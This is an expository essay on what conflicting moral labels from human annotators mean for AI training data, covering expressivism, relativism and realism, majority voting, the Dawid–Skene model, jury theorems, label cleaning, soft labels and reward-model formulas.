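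Later expressivists such as Simon Blackburn want more than this. They want moral judgements to contradict and support one another, so that people can reason with them. Kölbel argues that they must then accept a principle that does without truth:

(T*) If not-p, then it is a mistake to believe that p.

The proof now works again, without using the word "true". Ruth judges that p and Tom judges that not-p. If p, then not-not-p, so by (T*) Tom has made a mistake. If not-p, then by (T*) Ruth has made a mistake. Either way, one of them is mistaken.

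An expressivist can accept this conclusion and explain what it amounts to. According to MacFarlane, Allan Gibbard, another leading expressivist, uses "true" and "fact" in a minimal sense, in which it is true that pain is bad so long as pain is bad. Calling the claim true just repeats the judgement. An expressivist can treat "mistaken" the same way. When Ruth says that Tom is mistaken about the parent, she is making a further moral judgement from within her own outlook, and she doesn't need a neutral party to confirm it. Saying that one of them is mistaken then commits a person to very little, but to say which one, they have to decide whether the parent acted wrongly.

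On this reading, a developer who says that neither annotator is mistaken contradicts themselves. By (T*), if Tom has made no mistake, the parent did not act wrongly, and if Ruth has made no mistake, the parent did act wrongly. To remain neutral, the developer would say nothing about which of them is mistaken.

When two people disagree only in attitude, one attitude can still be better than the other. An annotator might know exactly what it is like to be stabbed and see nothing wrong with stabbing strangers. The other annotators may agree with this person on every fact, disagree only in attitude, and still think the person badly mistaken.

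Even moral relativists need not think all sides are equally good. Sodoma (2021) writes in *Moral Relativism, Metalinguistic Negotiation, and the Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* that relativists hold different moral systems to be in some sense on a par, but their opponents sometimes turn this into the claim that every system is as good as any other. That claim is implausible, and it is unclear from what standpoint anyone could make it, since it seems to require a standard above all the systems, which relativists deny exists.

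### Relativism about truth

Kölbel himself rejects (T). He proposes that the same claim can be true in one person's perspective and false in another's, and that to be mistaken is to believe something that is not true in one's *own* perspective. Lines 5 and 8 then no longer follow. Even if p is true in Ruth's perspective, Tom has made no mistake as long as p is false in his.

This does not allow people to believe whatever they like. People do not choose their perspectives, and someone who finds anchovies disgusting would be mistaken to believe that they are tasty. On some subjects, such as the number of chairs in a room, the rules for forming beliefs require everyone to agree, so faultless disagreement is impossible.

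Kölbel also considers the philosopher Huw Price's argument that people need a rule like (T). If a disagreement did not suggest that somebody was mistaken, people would have less reason to argue and would lose the chance to pool what they know. Kölbel accepts this for many subjects but not for all. For example, a teacher who dislikes chocolate ice cream will still let a child who is learning the word "delicious" apply it to chocolate ice cream.

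MacFarlane thinks a relativist needs a further element, which he illustrates with an example. Joey loves fish sticks at ten and says they are tasty, but at twenty he can't stand them. According to two theories, Joey was entitled to call them tasty at ten, but the theories differ over what he should do about that claim at twenty.

On the first theory, which MacFarlane calls nonindexical contextualism, the accuracy of a statement about taste depends on the speaker's taste when they made it. The boy's statement was accurate and still is, so the adult can let it stand. On MacFarlane's own theory, accuracy depends on the taste of whoever is now assessing the statement. The boy's statement is inaccurate by the adult's taste, so the adult has to take it back. Under MacFarlane's general retraction rule, a person must withdraw an earlier assertion if what they asserted is not true as assessed from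 their present situation. He thinks people do retract statements this way. He once told his mother that fish sticks were tasty, and he now says he was wrong, not merely that his tastes have changed.

A person can withdraw a statement without admitting fault. If all the evidence suggests that Uncle Jack is coming to lunch, it is reasonable to say so, and then to take it back when Aunt Sally rings to say that he has broken his leg.

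MacFarlane uses the same theory to define a sense of disagreement he calls preclusion of joint accuracy. Two people disagree in this sense if the accuracy of one view rules out the accuracy of the other, much as satisfying one desire can rule out satisfying another. Suppose Joey, now twenty, disagrees with a child who calls fish sticks tasty. Anyone who assesses the two opinions applies a single taste to both, so at most one can be accurate by that taste. Yet each opinion can be accurate by the taste of the person who holds it. That could not happen in a dispute about the age of the earth, where a view that is inaccurate for one assessor is inaccurate for all. MacFarlane therefore places taste between plain fact and reports of what one likes.

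He also advises against the phrase "faultless disagreement", because it can mean different things. Two people can disagree about the age of the earth and both be justified, if one of them has misleading evidence. They can also disagree about fish sticks while each obeys the rules for forming beliefs. But no one can coherently say "I disagree with you, but what you believe is true", because to think that a belief is true is to share it.

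### Whether the model for taste fits morals

Kölbel lists moral value among subjects on which disagreement might be faultless, but he takes most of his examples from taste because the intuition is strongest there. His explanation of why taste allows faultless disagreement does not easily apply to moral judgements. To believe that sardines are tasty is, other things being equal, to be inclined to eat them, and whether that inclination suits someone depends on their constitution. He says it would be crazy to require everyone to agree. Ruth's judgement is about what another parent may do to another child, and her own constitution does not obviously settle that.

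The retraction rule only partly fits moral changes of mind. It accounts for why a mother who used to defend reading her son's messages and now condemns it will take back what she said. But she may also feel that she ought to have known better, which Joey is unlikely to feel about fish sticks, and the rule doesn't account for that self-reproach.

MacFarlane extends his theory to the word "ought", but in his main example the assessors differ in what information they have. Ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts as flood water approaches. Someone who doesn't know which shaft the miners are in ought to block neither. Someone who knows the miners are in shaft A will judge that shaft A ought to be blocked. Both want to save the miners. The theory could help with annotators who picture different facts about the family, but the conflict between Ruth and Tom remains after they have agreed on the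 facts.

Sodoma objects that moral disagreement gives people a reason to reconsider their views. Suppose friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while another gets $45. Both should check their sums. But people who like liquorice don't need to reconsider whether it is tasty when they learn that a friend hates it. Moral disagreement seems to lie in between. But if truth is relative and each party is right by their own standards, their disagreement is no sign that either is mistaken. A relativist would have to say that people who reconsider eating meat after an argument with a vegetarian have misunderstood what they could learn from it.

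The objection is strongest where people know that their perspectives differ. Ruth doesn't know whether Tom's perspective differs from hers. For all she can tell, he shares her standards and has applied them better, so even a relativist could advise her to look at the item again.

### Error without blame, and disputes about words

If relativism fits morals badly, there are other ways to explain why neither annotator seems at fault. Hills (2013) argues in *Faultless Moral Disagreement* that moral realists can accept such disagreements if they take "faultless" to describe how well people form their beliefs. On this kind of account, either Ruth or Tom believes something false, but both may have reasoned well.

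This resembles the milder realism that Kölbel found puzzling, and his question applies here too. If neither person has missed anything, why did one of them go wrong? A realist could answer that people draw on their upbringing and experience when they judge moral cases, and that Ruth's and Tom's will never be quite the same. This answer is plausible, but a realist who gives it concedes that the two did not have the same evidence. If the account is right, a developer who establishes that both annotators were careful and well informed has not shown that there is no right answer, because an annotator can give a false label without being at fault.

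Sodoma prefers the "metalinguistic negotiation" explanation, which the philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell proposed in 2013. Suppose two people can both see how tall a man is, but one says "he's tall" and the other says "no, he isn't". They can't be disagreeing about his height, so they are probably disagreeing about how tall someone has to be to count as "tall". Sometimes the context already settles the threshold. In other cases, such as when two people who share an office argue about whether it is cold, they are negotiating what the threshold should be. People who argue over whether waterboarding is "torture" may also agree on exactly what it involves, but a lot depends on whether the word applies.

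Sodoma applies this to moral disputes between members of different communities. Each person uses "wrong" for what their own community's standards forbid, so their literal claims are compatible. But each also urges that the word *should* follow their own community's standards, and they disagree about that. They have a reason to argue because people use the word to help decide how to treat one another and what to hold one another responsible for.

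One objection is that people who argue about eating animals don't think they are arguing about a word. Sodoma replies that speakers can use language competently and still be wrong about how it works. She adds that a dispute about a word can also be a dispute about something important. She limits the account to disputes between communities, so it would cover Ruth and Tom only if they came from different communities.

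The account complicates an obvious remedy for conflicting labels, which is to define the word in the instructions. If one annotator uses "wrong" for anything regrettable and another only for what deserves blame, a definition may clear up the misunderstanding and remove the conflict. But if the annotators are disputing what the word should cover, a definition decides the dispute in favour of one side.

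### What ordinary speakers think

Several of these arguments appeal to what people would naturally say, and Khoo and Knobe tested this in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*. In their story, a man called Dylan buys an expensive knife and tests it by stabbing a random passer-by. Sam says that Dylan did nothing morally wrong, and Jim says that he did. Some participants read that Sam came from their own culture. Others read a version that replaced Sam with a member of an Amazonian tribe or an extraterrestrial. Each participant answered one question on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree).

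In the first experiment, with 248 people, some participants rated whether it was appropriate for Jim to reject the other speaker's claim by saying "No", and others rated whether at least one of the two judgements must be incorrect. The second, with 521 people, replaced the question about "No" with a direct question about whether the speakers disagreed. The third, with 299 people, repeated the extraterrestrial case from the first and added a factual control, in which an extraterrestrial says that Napoleon always went into battle on a helicopter and Jim replies, "No, Napoleon never went into battle on a helicopter."

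| Experiment and case | "No" is appropriate, or they disagree | One must be incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 1: same culture | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| 1: Amazonian tribe | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| 1: extraterrestrial | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| 2: same culture | 6.04 | 5.4 |
| 2: Amazonian tribe | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| 2: extraterrestrial | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| 3: extraterrestrial, stabbing | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| 3: extraterrestrial, Napoleon | 5.6 | 5.2 |

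Only the gap for extraterrestrials was statistically significant in the first experiment, but all three gaps were significant in the larger second experiment. The Napoleon control produced no significant gap, so participants were not simply reluctant to call an extraterrestrial incorrect. But that control used the question about "No", and nobody ran a matching control for the direct question about disagreement.

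Khoo and Knobe conclude that people regard some moral disputes as disagreements in which neither side has to be incorrect. They do not claim that people are right about this, but they do claim that the results count against any theory on which the meaning of "wrong" guarantees that one side is incorrect. That includes expressivism combined with a minimal account of truth, the position that lets an expressivist accept Kölbel's conclusion. They suggest instead that speakers can disagree by making incompatible proposals, as when one says "Let's get a coffee" and the other says "No, let's get a beer". This may describe conversations well, but annotators who label alone do not make proposals to one another.

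The average rating of 4.2 is close to the midpoint of the scale, and individual answers varied widely, so it doesn't show that participants agreed that both speakers could be correct. Each person answered only one question, so the experiments also don't show how many people would accept both that the speakers disagree and that neither has to be incorrect. When the speakers came from the same culture, which is the closest case to most annotator pools, participants leaned towards saying that somebody was incorrect. They might have leaned less that way if the case had involved a teenager's messages rather than a stabbing, since other studies have found that people are more willing to allow two correct answers on controversial questions.

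There is also some doubt about what these answers measure. *Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sousa and colleagues criticized the earlier study from which Khoo and Knobe took their method. According to this criticism, participants may assume that people from remote cultures have not fully understood what Dylan did. If so, their answers reflect that assumption and are little evidence of whether moral truth is relative.

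Moss and colleagues suggest instead that people who say both sides can be correct are signalling that they tolerate disagreement. In their first study, 210 Americans read how a man called John answered when asked whether two people who disagree about a moral issue can both be correct. Participants who read that each could be correct by their own standards rated John as more tolerant, more empathic and of better character than did those who read that at most one could be correct. They also thought he would make a better colleague, neighbour or friend. A second study found the same pattern, except that participants thought the answer that at most one could be correct showed greater moral seriousness.

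In a later study, participants chose the answer they thought would impress somebody who agreed or disagreed with them, and their answers changed with the audience. So people seem to know what impression each answer gives. But in the fifth study, telling participants that such a person would actually evaluate them had no detectable effect on their answers. Either the participants did not believe that anyone would judge them, or concern for reputation affects these answers less than the theory suggests. A developer who asked Ruth whether Tom could also be right might learn how tolerant she wants to seem, but the evidence that people answer for this reason is weak.

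## The view that one side of the conflict is in error

For a moral realist, the split over the parent is like any other conflict of testimony. The parent either acted wrongly or did not, and each label is a report on that question, which can be mistaken. On this view, either the six annotators or the four are wrong, and the developer should find out which and train the model on the right answer.

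### The case for treating conflict as error

Conflict alone is seldom a reason to conclude that a question has no right answer. When doctors disagree about a diagnosis, no one concludes that the patient has no particular illness. Someone who thinks that a slave-owning society was mistaken about slavery, and not merely different, already accepts that many sincere people can be wrong about a moral question. A realist need not accuse those people of carelessness. But if the parent did act wrongly, the four dissenting labels are false, and a model trained on them is learning from errors.

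Some labels are also simple mistakes, which people can recognise whatever they think about moral truth. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), both trained as philosophers, relabelled 100 randomly chosen prompts from each of three categories in the dataset built by Hendrycks and colleagues. They disagreed with the crowd workers on 19 per cent of the pairs that the workers had ranked by pleasantness, and judged that 17 per cent of those pairs needed more context to answer correctly. They regard their own labels as more expert, but training in philosophy does not obviously help someone judge which of two experiences is more pleasant. The disagreement therefore shows that the labels are unreliable, but not that the crowd workers were the ones who erred.

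*VariErr NLI* (2024) tests for labelling errors without relying on experts. Four annotators labelled how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other, and explained each label. In a second round they judged the explanations, including their own. A label counted as an error only if every annotator who had given it rejected their own explanation. By this standard, "not wrong" would be an error on the parent item only if all four dissenters rejected their own reasons when shown them again.

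Researchers can also ask the same person the same question twice. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) had 1,410 participants choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the scenarios twice in each of five sessions. If there is a right answer, a participant who picks one patient and later picks the other in the same scenario must have been wrong at least once. A switch between sessions could be a sincere change of mind, but a switch within a single session is less likely to be one.

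### Majority voting and the Dawid and Skene model

Suppose that every annotator is right with the same probability p, that their errors are independent, and that before seeing any labels the developer thinks "wrong" and "not wrong" equally likely. If the parent acted wrongly, six annotators are right and four are mistaken, which has probability p⁶(1 − p)⁴ for these particular people. If the parent did not, the probability is p⁴(1 − p)⁶. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that the majority is right:

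(p / (1 − p))²

If annotators are right 80 per cent of the time, the odds that a six-to-four majority is right are 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94 per cent. If they are right 60 per cent of the time, the odds are 2.25 to 1, or about 69 per cent. The odds equal p/(1 − p) raised to the power of the majority's margin, where p is the annotators' accuracy, so with p fixed, a split of 51 to 49 is as informative as a split of six to four.

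A six-to-four split is also evidence about p, the probability that each annotator is right. Ten annotators will split six to four, in either direction, on only about 9 per cent of items if each is right 80 per cent of the time, but on about 36 per cent of items if each is right 60 per cent of the time. When the split is this close, the developer should therefore put more trust in the 69 per cent estimate that the majority is right, which assumes 60 per cent accuracy, than in the 94 per cent estimate, which assumes 80 per cent.

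A majority vote gives every annotator equal weight, though some are probably more accurate than others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing any of the right answers. They were working on patient records, where several doctors may take a history from the same patient and write down different things. Applied to moral labels, the method assumes that each item has a hidden right answer and that each annotator has a fixed probability of giving each label when a given answer is right. The developer then proceeds as follows:

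1. Take the majority label on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with the provisional answers to estimate how often that annotator makes each kind of mistake, and count how common each answer is.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of each answer on every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities in place of the provisional answers, until the estimates stop changing.

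In step 3, the probability that k is the right answer is proportional to

π(k) × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × …

where π(k) is the share of items whose answer is k, y₁ is the label that annotator 1 gave, and θ₁(k, y₁) is the probability that annotator 1 gives that label when the answer is k. A simpler version, which *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2018) calls the one-coin model, has a single error rate for each annotator.

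The result can overturn a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which two annotators choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. Only 20 per cent of items belong to category 1, and the first two annotators mistakenly put category 2 items there 40 and 30 per cent of the time. The third makes fewer mistakes. The product for category 1 is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975, and for category 2 it is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768, so the category that won the vote has a probability of only 11 per cent. Similarly, if the six who condemned the parent are right 60 per cent of the time and the four dissenters 80 per cent, the probability that the parent acted wrongly falls to about 4 per cent.

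Developers have applied such methods to data about values. For *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2023), three annotators said which of 54 values each argument drew on. The researchers used a related program, MACE, to merge the answers into "a single ground truth", and checked by hand the cases where MACE's confidence was close to 50:50.

### How a lasting conflict looks to the method

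Because nobody supplies the right answers, an annotator's estimated accuracy depends on how much they agree with the others. This method works well for finding people who click at random, but less well for finding those who are wrong about morality.

Suppose the ten annotators label ten items, each of which splits six to four, and the developer fits the one-coin model with both answers equally likely in advance. If the dissenters rotate so that everyone dissents on four items, each annotator's estimated accuracy falls with each round of fitting until it reaches 50 per cent, which would mean the labels carry no information. If the same four people dissent every time, the model estimates that the six are almost certainly right, and the four wrong, on every item. Krippendorff's alpha is the same in both cases.

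Two camps with a standing conflict of attitude could easily produce the labels in which the same four annotators dissent. The developer would then have very high confidence in the majority's answers because the conflict was so consistent. But the model would fit those labels just as well if the four were always right and the six always wrong, and the method arrives at the six's answers only because it starts from the majority vote. Adding ninety items on which all ten agree would break the tie, but only because there are fewer mistakes to assume if four people are wrong than if six are.

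Passonneau and Carpenter recognise a version of this problem. An annotator who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, if the method can identify them. But if too many annotators are like this, they write, the model "cannot separate the truth from the lies". They saw no sign of such annotators in their own data on word meanings. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) reports that majority voting is robust to errors in the model's assumptions, while the Dawid and Skene method is sensitive to them. A developer who doubts the assumptions may therefore do better with a majority vote.

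### When more annotators help

The classic argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches 1. The theorem covers groups of odd size, so that there are no ties. The table gives the probability that the majority is right before anyone has seen the labels.

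| Number of annotators | Each right 40% of the time | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| 5 | 32% | 68% | 94% |
| 11 | 25% | 75% | 99% |
| 25 | 15% | 85% | over 99.9% |

Increasing the number of annotators from one to 25 raises the chance that the majority is right from 60 to 85 per cent if each annotator is right 60 per cent of the time, but lowers it from 40 to 15 per cent if each is right 40 per cent of the time.

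A developer therefore needs reason to think that annotators do better than chance on moral questions. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, observe that people who are systematically worse than chance could correct this by reversing all their judgements once they found out. But someone would first have to discover the error, and nothing will ever settle the parent item in the way that a post-mortem may settle which doctor was right.

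The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this its main metaphysical assumption and suggest that whether it holds may depend on the question. Asking British voters whether they prefer to remain in the European Union invites them to state a preference, but asking whether membership is better for the country seems to invite a judgement that could be mistaken. Annotators who say whether they disapprove of the parent are like voters stating a preference. Realists and their opponents disagree about whether annotators who say that the parent acted wrongly are making a judgement that could be mistaken.

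### Errors that annotators share

Annotators usually work alone, but that does not make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that people who never communicate may still have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts or sat in the same hot room, and anything that misleads one of them is then likely to mislead the others.

A shared upbringing can make the majority view of a group of annotators much less reliable. Suppose 25 annotators all come from a place where parents routinely read their children's letters. On any item, each annotator has a 50 per cent chance of answering as that upbringing suggests, and otherwise judges independently. Suppose also that the upbringing points to the right answer on 60 per cent of items, and that independent judgement is right 60 per cent of the time. Each annotator is then right 60 per cent of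 the time overall. But on items where the upbringing points to the wrong answer, each is right only 30 per cent of the time, and the majority is nearly always wrong. Across all items, the majority is right about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent if all 25 judged independently. Adding a thousand more annotators from the same place would not help.

Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss a similar case in which voters sometimes copy an opinion leader. A very large group is still almost certain to be right, but only if each voter's chance of copying is below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the chance that a voter who doesn't copy is right. If p is 60 per cent, the limit is one in six.

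A developer could group together the items on which the same influences are at work. With the effect of upbringing held fixed, the annotators' remaining errors may well be independent, but on some of those items they will be wrong more often than right, so Condorcet's other condition fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two conditions are almost never justified together. Under a weaker theorem, larger groups still do better as long as their members are competent more often than not, but even a huge majority is right only about as often as the shared influences favour the correct answer.

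Realists therefore have a good reason to recruit annotators from different backgrounds, even though this will probably produce more conflicting labels. Most of the thirteen research assistants who annotated the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus were at least slightly liberal, so their labels are not thirteen independent judgments.

### Departures from a written instruction

An annotator can also make a mistake by failing to follow the instructions, and a developer can identify this error without any view about moral truth. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive annotation, in which the developer wants each annotator's own view, from prescriptive annotation, in which the developer writes down one view and asks every annotator to apply it. If annotators disagree under a prescriptive scheme, either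 somebody misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate, and the developer should correct the problem.

Suppose the guidelines for the parent item require the label "wrong" for any secret reading of a child's messages unless the item mentions a danger to the child. The item mentions none, so the four dissenters are in error, even if the guidelines are morally mistaken and the parent did nothing wrong.

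Röttger and colleagues tested the effect of guidelines by having 60 annotators label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not hateful. One group of twenty was asked, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another group applied detailed guidelines, and a control group had only a short definition of hate speech.

| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
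| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement, but the short definition did not. The tweets that divided the control group, which had only the definition, also didn't differ systematically from those that divided the group giving their own views, so people with only a definition probably relied on their own opinions. A developer who supplied one line of instruction therefore has weak grounds for calling the dissenters careless.

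High agreement under detailed guidelines doesn't show that the annotators share the view they are applying, or that the view is right, because the developer has settled the moral question in advance. Röttger and colleagues see it as an advantage that the guidelines put this choice in writing, where others can challenge it. They also accept that no guidelines cover every case. Even the 300 pages of guidelines that Facebook's moderators reportedly used must have left gaps, which annotators can fill only with their own judgement.

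### Removing suspect labels

Many datasets were annotated without detailed guidelines, and developers may want to clean them afterwards. Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022) tried two ways of doing this in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*. They used three datasets in which annotators had marked the moral concerns expressed in tweets, news articles and Reddit comments.

One way was to discard whole texts on which annotators disagreed. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, −Σ P log P, where P is each label's share of the labels on a text. Entropy is zero when all annotators agree and highest when the labels are evenly spread. With base-2 logarithms, the parent item has an entropy of 0.97 out of 1, so it would be among the first texts discarded.

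The other way was to discard individual labels. A language model converted each text into a point in space, with similar texts close together. For each label on a text, the researchers calculated the text's average distance from other texts with that label (a) and from texts with the nearest alternative label (b). The label's silhouette coefficient, (b − a)/max(a, b), is low when the text resembles texts that carry a different label. The researchers discarded the labels with the lowest coefficients. If most texts about parents prying into teenagers' lives carried the label "wrong", this method would tend to remove the four dissenting labels and keep the six.

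Mokhberian and colleagues then trained a classifier on the remaining data. Removing low-silhouette labels improved its scores on all three datasets, but removing the same proportion at random did not. Removing high-entropy texts helped on the tweets and only slightly on the Reddit comments, but did not help on the news articles. Each news annotator looked for only one assigned moral concern, so many passages had a single label and an entropy of zero, whether or not that label was right.

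These results don't establish that the removed labels were wrong. The researchers cleaned each dataset before dividing it into training and test portions, so the test labels had been filtered too. Removing labels that don't match those on similar texts makes the remaining labels easier to predict from the text, so a classifier should score better even if every removed label was a considered judgement. The comparison with random removal shows that the filter picks out labels that are hard to predict, but a minority's moral views may also be hard to predict. One of the paper's examples is a tweet welcoming the arrest of six police officers over the death of Freddie Gray. The researchers say its labels depend on whether the annotator supports the police.

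Testing the classifier on unfiltered labels would be fairer, though it would still measure only agreement with annotators. A more informative test would return the removed labels to the people who gave them, as in *VariErr NLI*, and count how many they withdrew. Mokhberian and colleagues themselves warn that filtering could remove the labels of particular demographic groups, and they suggest prioritizing the retention of labels from minorities.

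### Whether a moral benchmark needs moral truth

Once developers have chosen the "right" labels, they often score models against them. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark for ethics. A benchmark needs a ground truth to compare a model's answers with, so anyone who builds one for ethics presupposes that there are moral facts and that people can discover them. If moral realism is false, there are no such facts to serve as the ground truth. LaCroix and Luccioni argue only that AI researchers are not entitled to take realism for granted, not that it is false.

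LaCroix and Luccioni's main example is the Moral Machine, an online game that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The answers show what people say they want on average, but it doesn't follow that a car should act that way. If a model matched the answers perfectly, that would show only that it agreed with the players' opinions. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about values instead of ethics, because developers would then have to say whose values they mean.

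A realist can accept much of this. A contested claim can still be true, and a developer can state that the benchmark assumes moral facts. The developer also does not need full realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that jury theorems need only a standard of correctness independent of the vote, which a society's shared construction of its moral rules might supply. Even an expressivist can say that an annotator who approves of stabbing strangers is mistaken, and can want a model that does not copy that annotator's label.

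LaCroix and Luccioni add that benchmarks would fail even if realism were true, because the world contains far more situations than any dataset can cover. This is a reason not to certify a model as ethical based on a high score, but a much weaker reason to think the score measures nothing, since tests in every subject cover only a sample of cases.

The realist has more trouble showing that the labels track the moral facts. A developer could check annotators against items whose answers hardly anyone disputes, such as the stabbing, and discard the labels of people who fail. But Ruth and Tom would both pass, so the developer would learn very little about which of them is right about the parent.

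## The view that conflicting labels should be averaged

A developer who cannot tell whether Ruth or Tom is right about the parent can train the model on the average of the ten labels, 0.6. This keeps the size of the majority, which a majority vote discards. Averaging is also simple, because the developer does not have to estimate anyone's error rate, ask annotators about their backgrounds or decide whether moral questions have right answers.

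Averaging also gives every annotator the same influence. If either Tom or Ruth changed their label, the average would move by 0.1. Under a majority vote, all four dissenters could change their labels without changing the result. The Dawid and Skene method is more unequal still, because it gives extra weight to people who tend to agree with the rest.

### Soft labels and cross-entropy

A model trained on soft labels outputs a probability q that an annotator would choose "wrong". The training procedure adjusts q to reduce a quantity called cross-entropy, which for the parent item is

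−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

When the target is the annotators' 60/40 split, the cross-entropy is lowest, at about 0.67, if the model gives the majority label a probability q of 0.6. It rises to about 0.98 at q = 0.9, so the model does best by matching the annotators' shares. When the target is the majority label alone, the cross-entropy is −ln q, which keeps falling as q approaches 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty about an item that divided its annotators.

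*Scruples* provided an early test. Its larger part contains 32,766 stories and about 627,000 verdicts from the Reddit forum that also supplied Hendrycks and colleagues' longer scenarios. The researchers trained the same language model on majority labels and on soft labels, then compared its predictions with the actual shares of verdicts. Soft labels reduced the cross-entropy from 1.043 to 1.027. The researchers estimated that a perfect predictor of the shares would score about 0.74, so soft labels closed only about a twentieth of the gap.

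The researchers also noticed that an output of 0.5 is ambiguous. It can mean a confident prediction that half of all people would blame the poster, or even odds between everybody and nobody doing so. They therefore had the model output a positive number for each answer. With two answers, outputs of 6 and 4 imply an expected share of 0.6, as do 600 and 400. But the small numbers leave the share uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, and the large ones by less than 2. This method predicted the shares about as well as ordinary soft labels. It separates the model's uncertainty from the split among people, but it does not show how sure each person was.

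General-purpose language models don't seem to reproduce such shares without being trained to. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), Russo, Röttger and colleagues collected 51,776 verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas from the same forum and had ten models judge each dilemma as many times as people had. The GPT models' share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by 0.25 on average, and by about 0.34 where people were almost evenly split. On those dilemmas, even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable". The researchers had not trained the models on the shares, so this isn't evidence against soft labels. If anything, it suggests that developers who want a model to reproduce a split need to train it to.

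### How a split becomes a score

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, using a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Suppose a user describes the parent and asks a chatbot for its opinion. One reply condemns the parent and another defends the parent, and six annotators out of ten prefer the condemnation. The Bradley–Terry model gives the two replies scores r₁ and r₂ and predicts that a share σ(r₁ − r₂) of annotators will prefer the first. The prediction matches the data when

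r₁ − r₂ = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

A nine-to-one split would give a difference of ln 9, or about 2.2. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that the model can represent disagreement only by shrinking this difference. A difference of 0.41 would also fit ten people who all find the replies almost equally good and lean slightly towards the condemnation.

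The chatbot need not reproduce the split either. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for a chatbot fully optimised against a reward model: the probability of each reply is proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either reply and gives no others. It will then condemn the parent 60 per cent of the time if β = 1, matching the annotators, but 88 per cent of the time if β = 5, even though the reward model recorded the split accurately. Many developers also reduce the comparisons to majority labels before fitting the reward model, as Halpern and colleagues note, so the reward model is never trained on the split.

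### Averaging beliefs and averaging attitudes

The meaning of an average of 0.6 depends on what the labels express. If they express beliefs, the average pools probabilities. If each of the ten annotators is 60 per cent sure that the parent acted wrongly, the average is 0.6 and the variance between annotators (the average squared distance from the mean) is 0. If six are certain that the parent acted wrongly and four are certain that the parent did not, the average is still 0.6, but the variance is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A model that outputs only the average gives the same output in both cases.

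Reporting the variance alongside the average helps, but it can't replace the average. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) calculates the variance of yes-or-no labels as p(1 − p), where p is the share of one answer, and notes that shares of 0.2 and 0.8 have the same variance although the majorities are opposed. Yes-or-no labels may also misrepresent the beliefs behind them. If ten people are each 60 per cent sure that an act is wrong, and each chooses the answer they think more likely, all ten labels are "wrong" and the average is 1 rather than 0.6.

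Averaging is also not always the right way to combine beliefs. If the ten annotators had each gone from 50 to 60 per cent confident that the parent acted wrongly, based on independent evidence, their combined evidence would support odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The average of 60 per cent is more reasonable if they all relied on the same evidence.

The size of a split is a poor guide to how sure people are. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, used a language model to classify which commenters sounded certain across 54,827 verdicts on 135 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum. When the minority was smaller than about 30 per cent, the majority was usually more certain, but as the split approached even, either side could be the more certain one. In an experiment with 2,159 other people, participants who saw how the forum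 had voted changed their verdict or became less confident in 15.9 per cent of cases, compared with 5.3 per cent in a control group. They may have treated the votes as evidence about a question with a right answer, but a wish to fit in would have the same effect.

If the labels express attitudes, averaging them combines strengths of feeling. Suppose ten people rate a school's plan to read its pupils' messages. Six mildly approve (+1) and four strongly disapprove (−3). The average is (6 − 12)/10 = −0.6, so the plan fails although most people favour it. This may be the right result if strong objections should count for more than mild approval. But averaging assumes that everyone uses the scale in the same way. If the four objectors tend to exaggerate, and mean by −3 only what anyone else would mean by −1.5, the corrected average is exactly 0. We cannot tell from the ratings alone whether they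 exaggerate.

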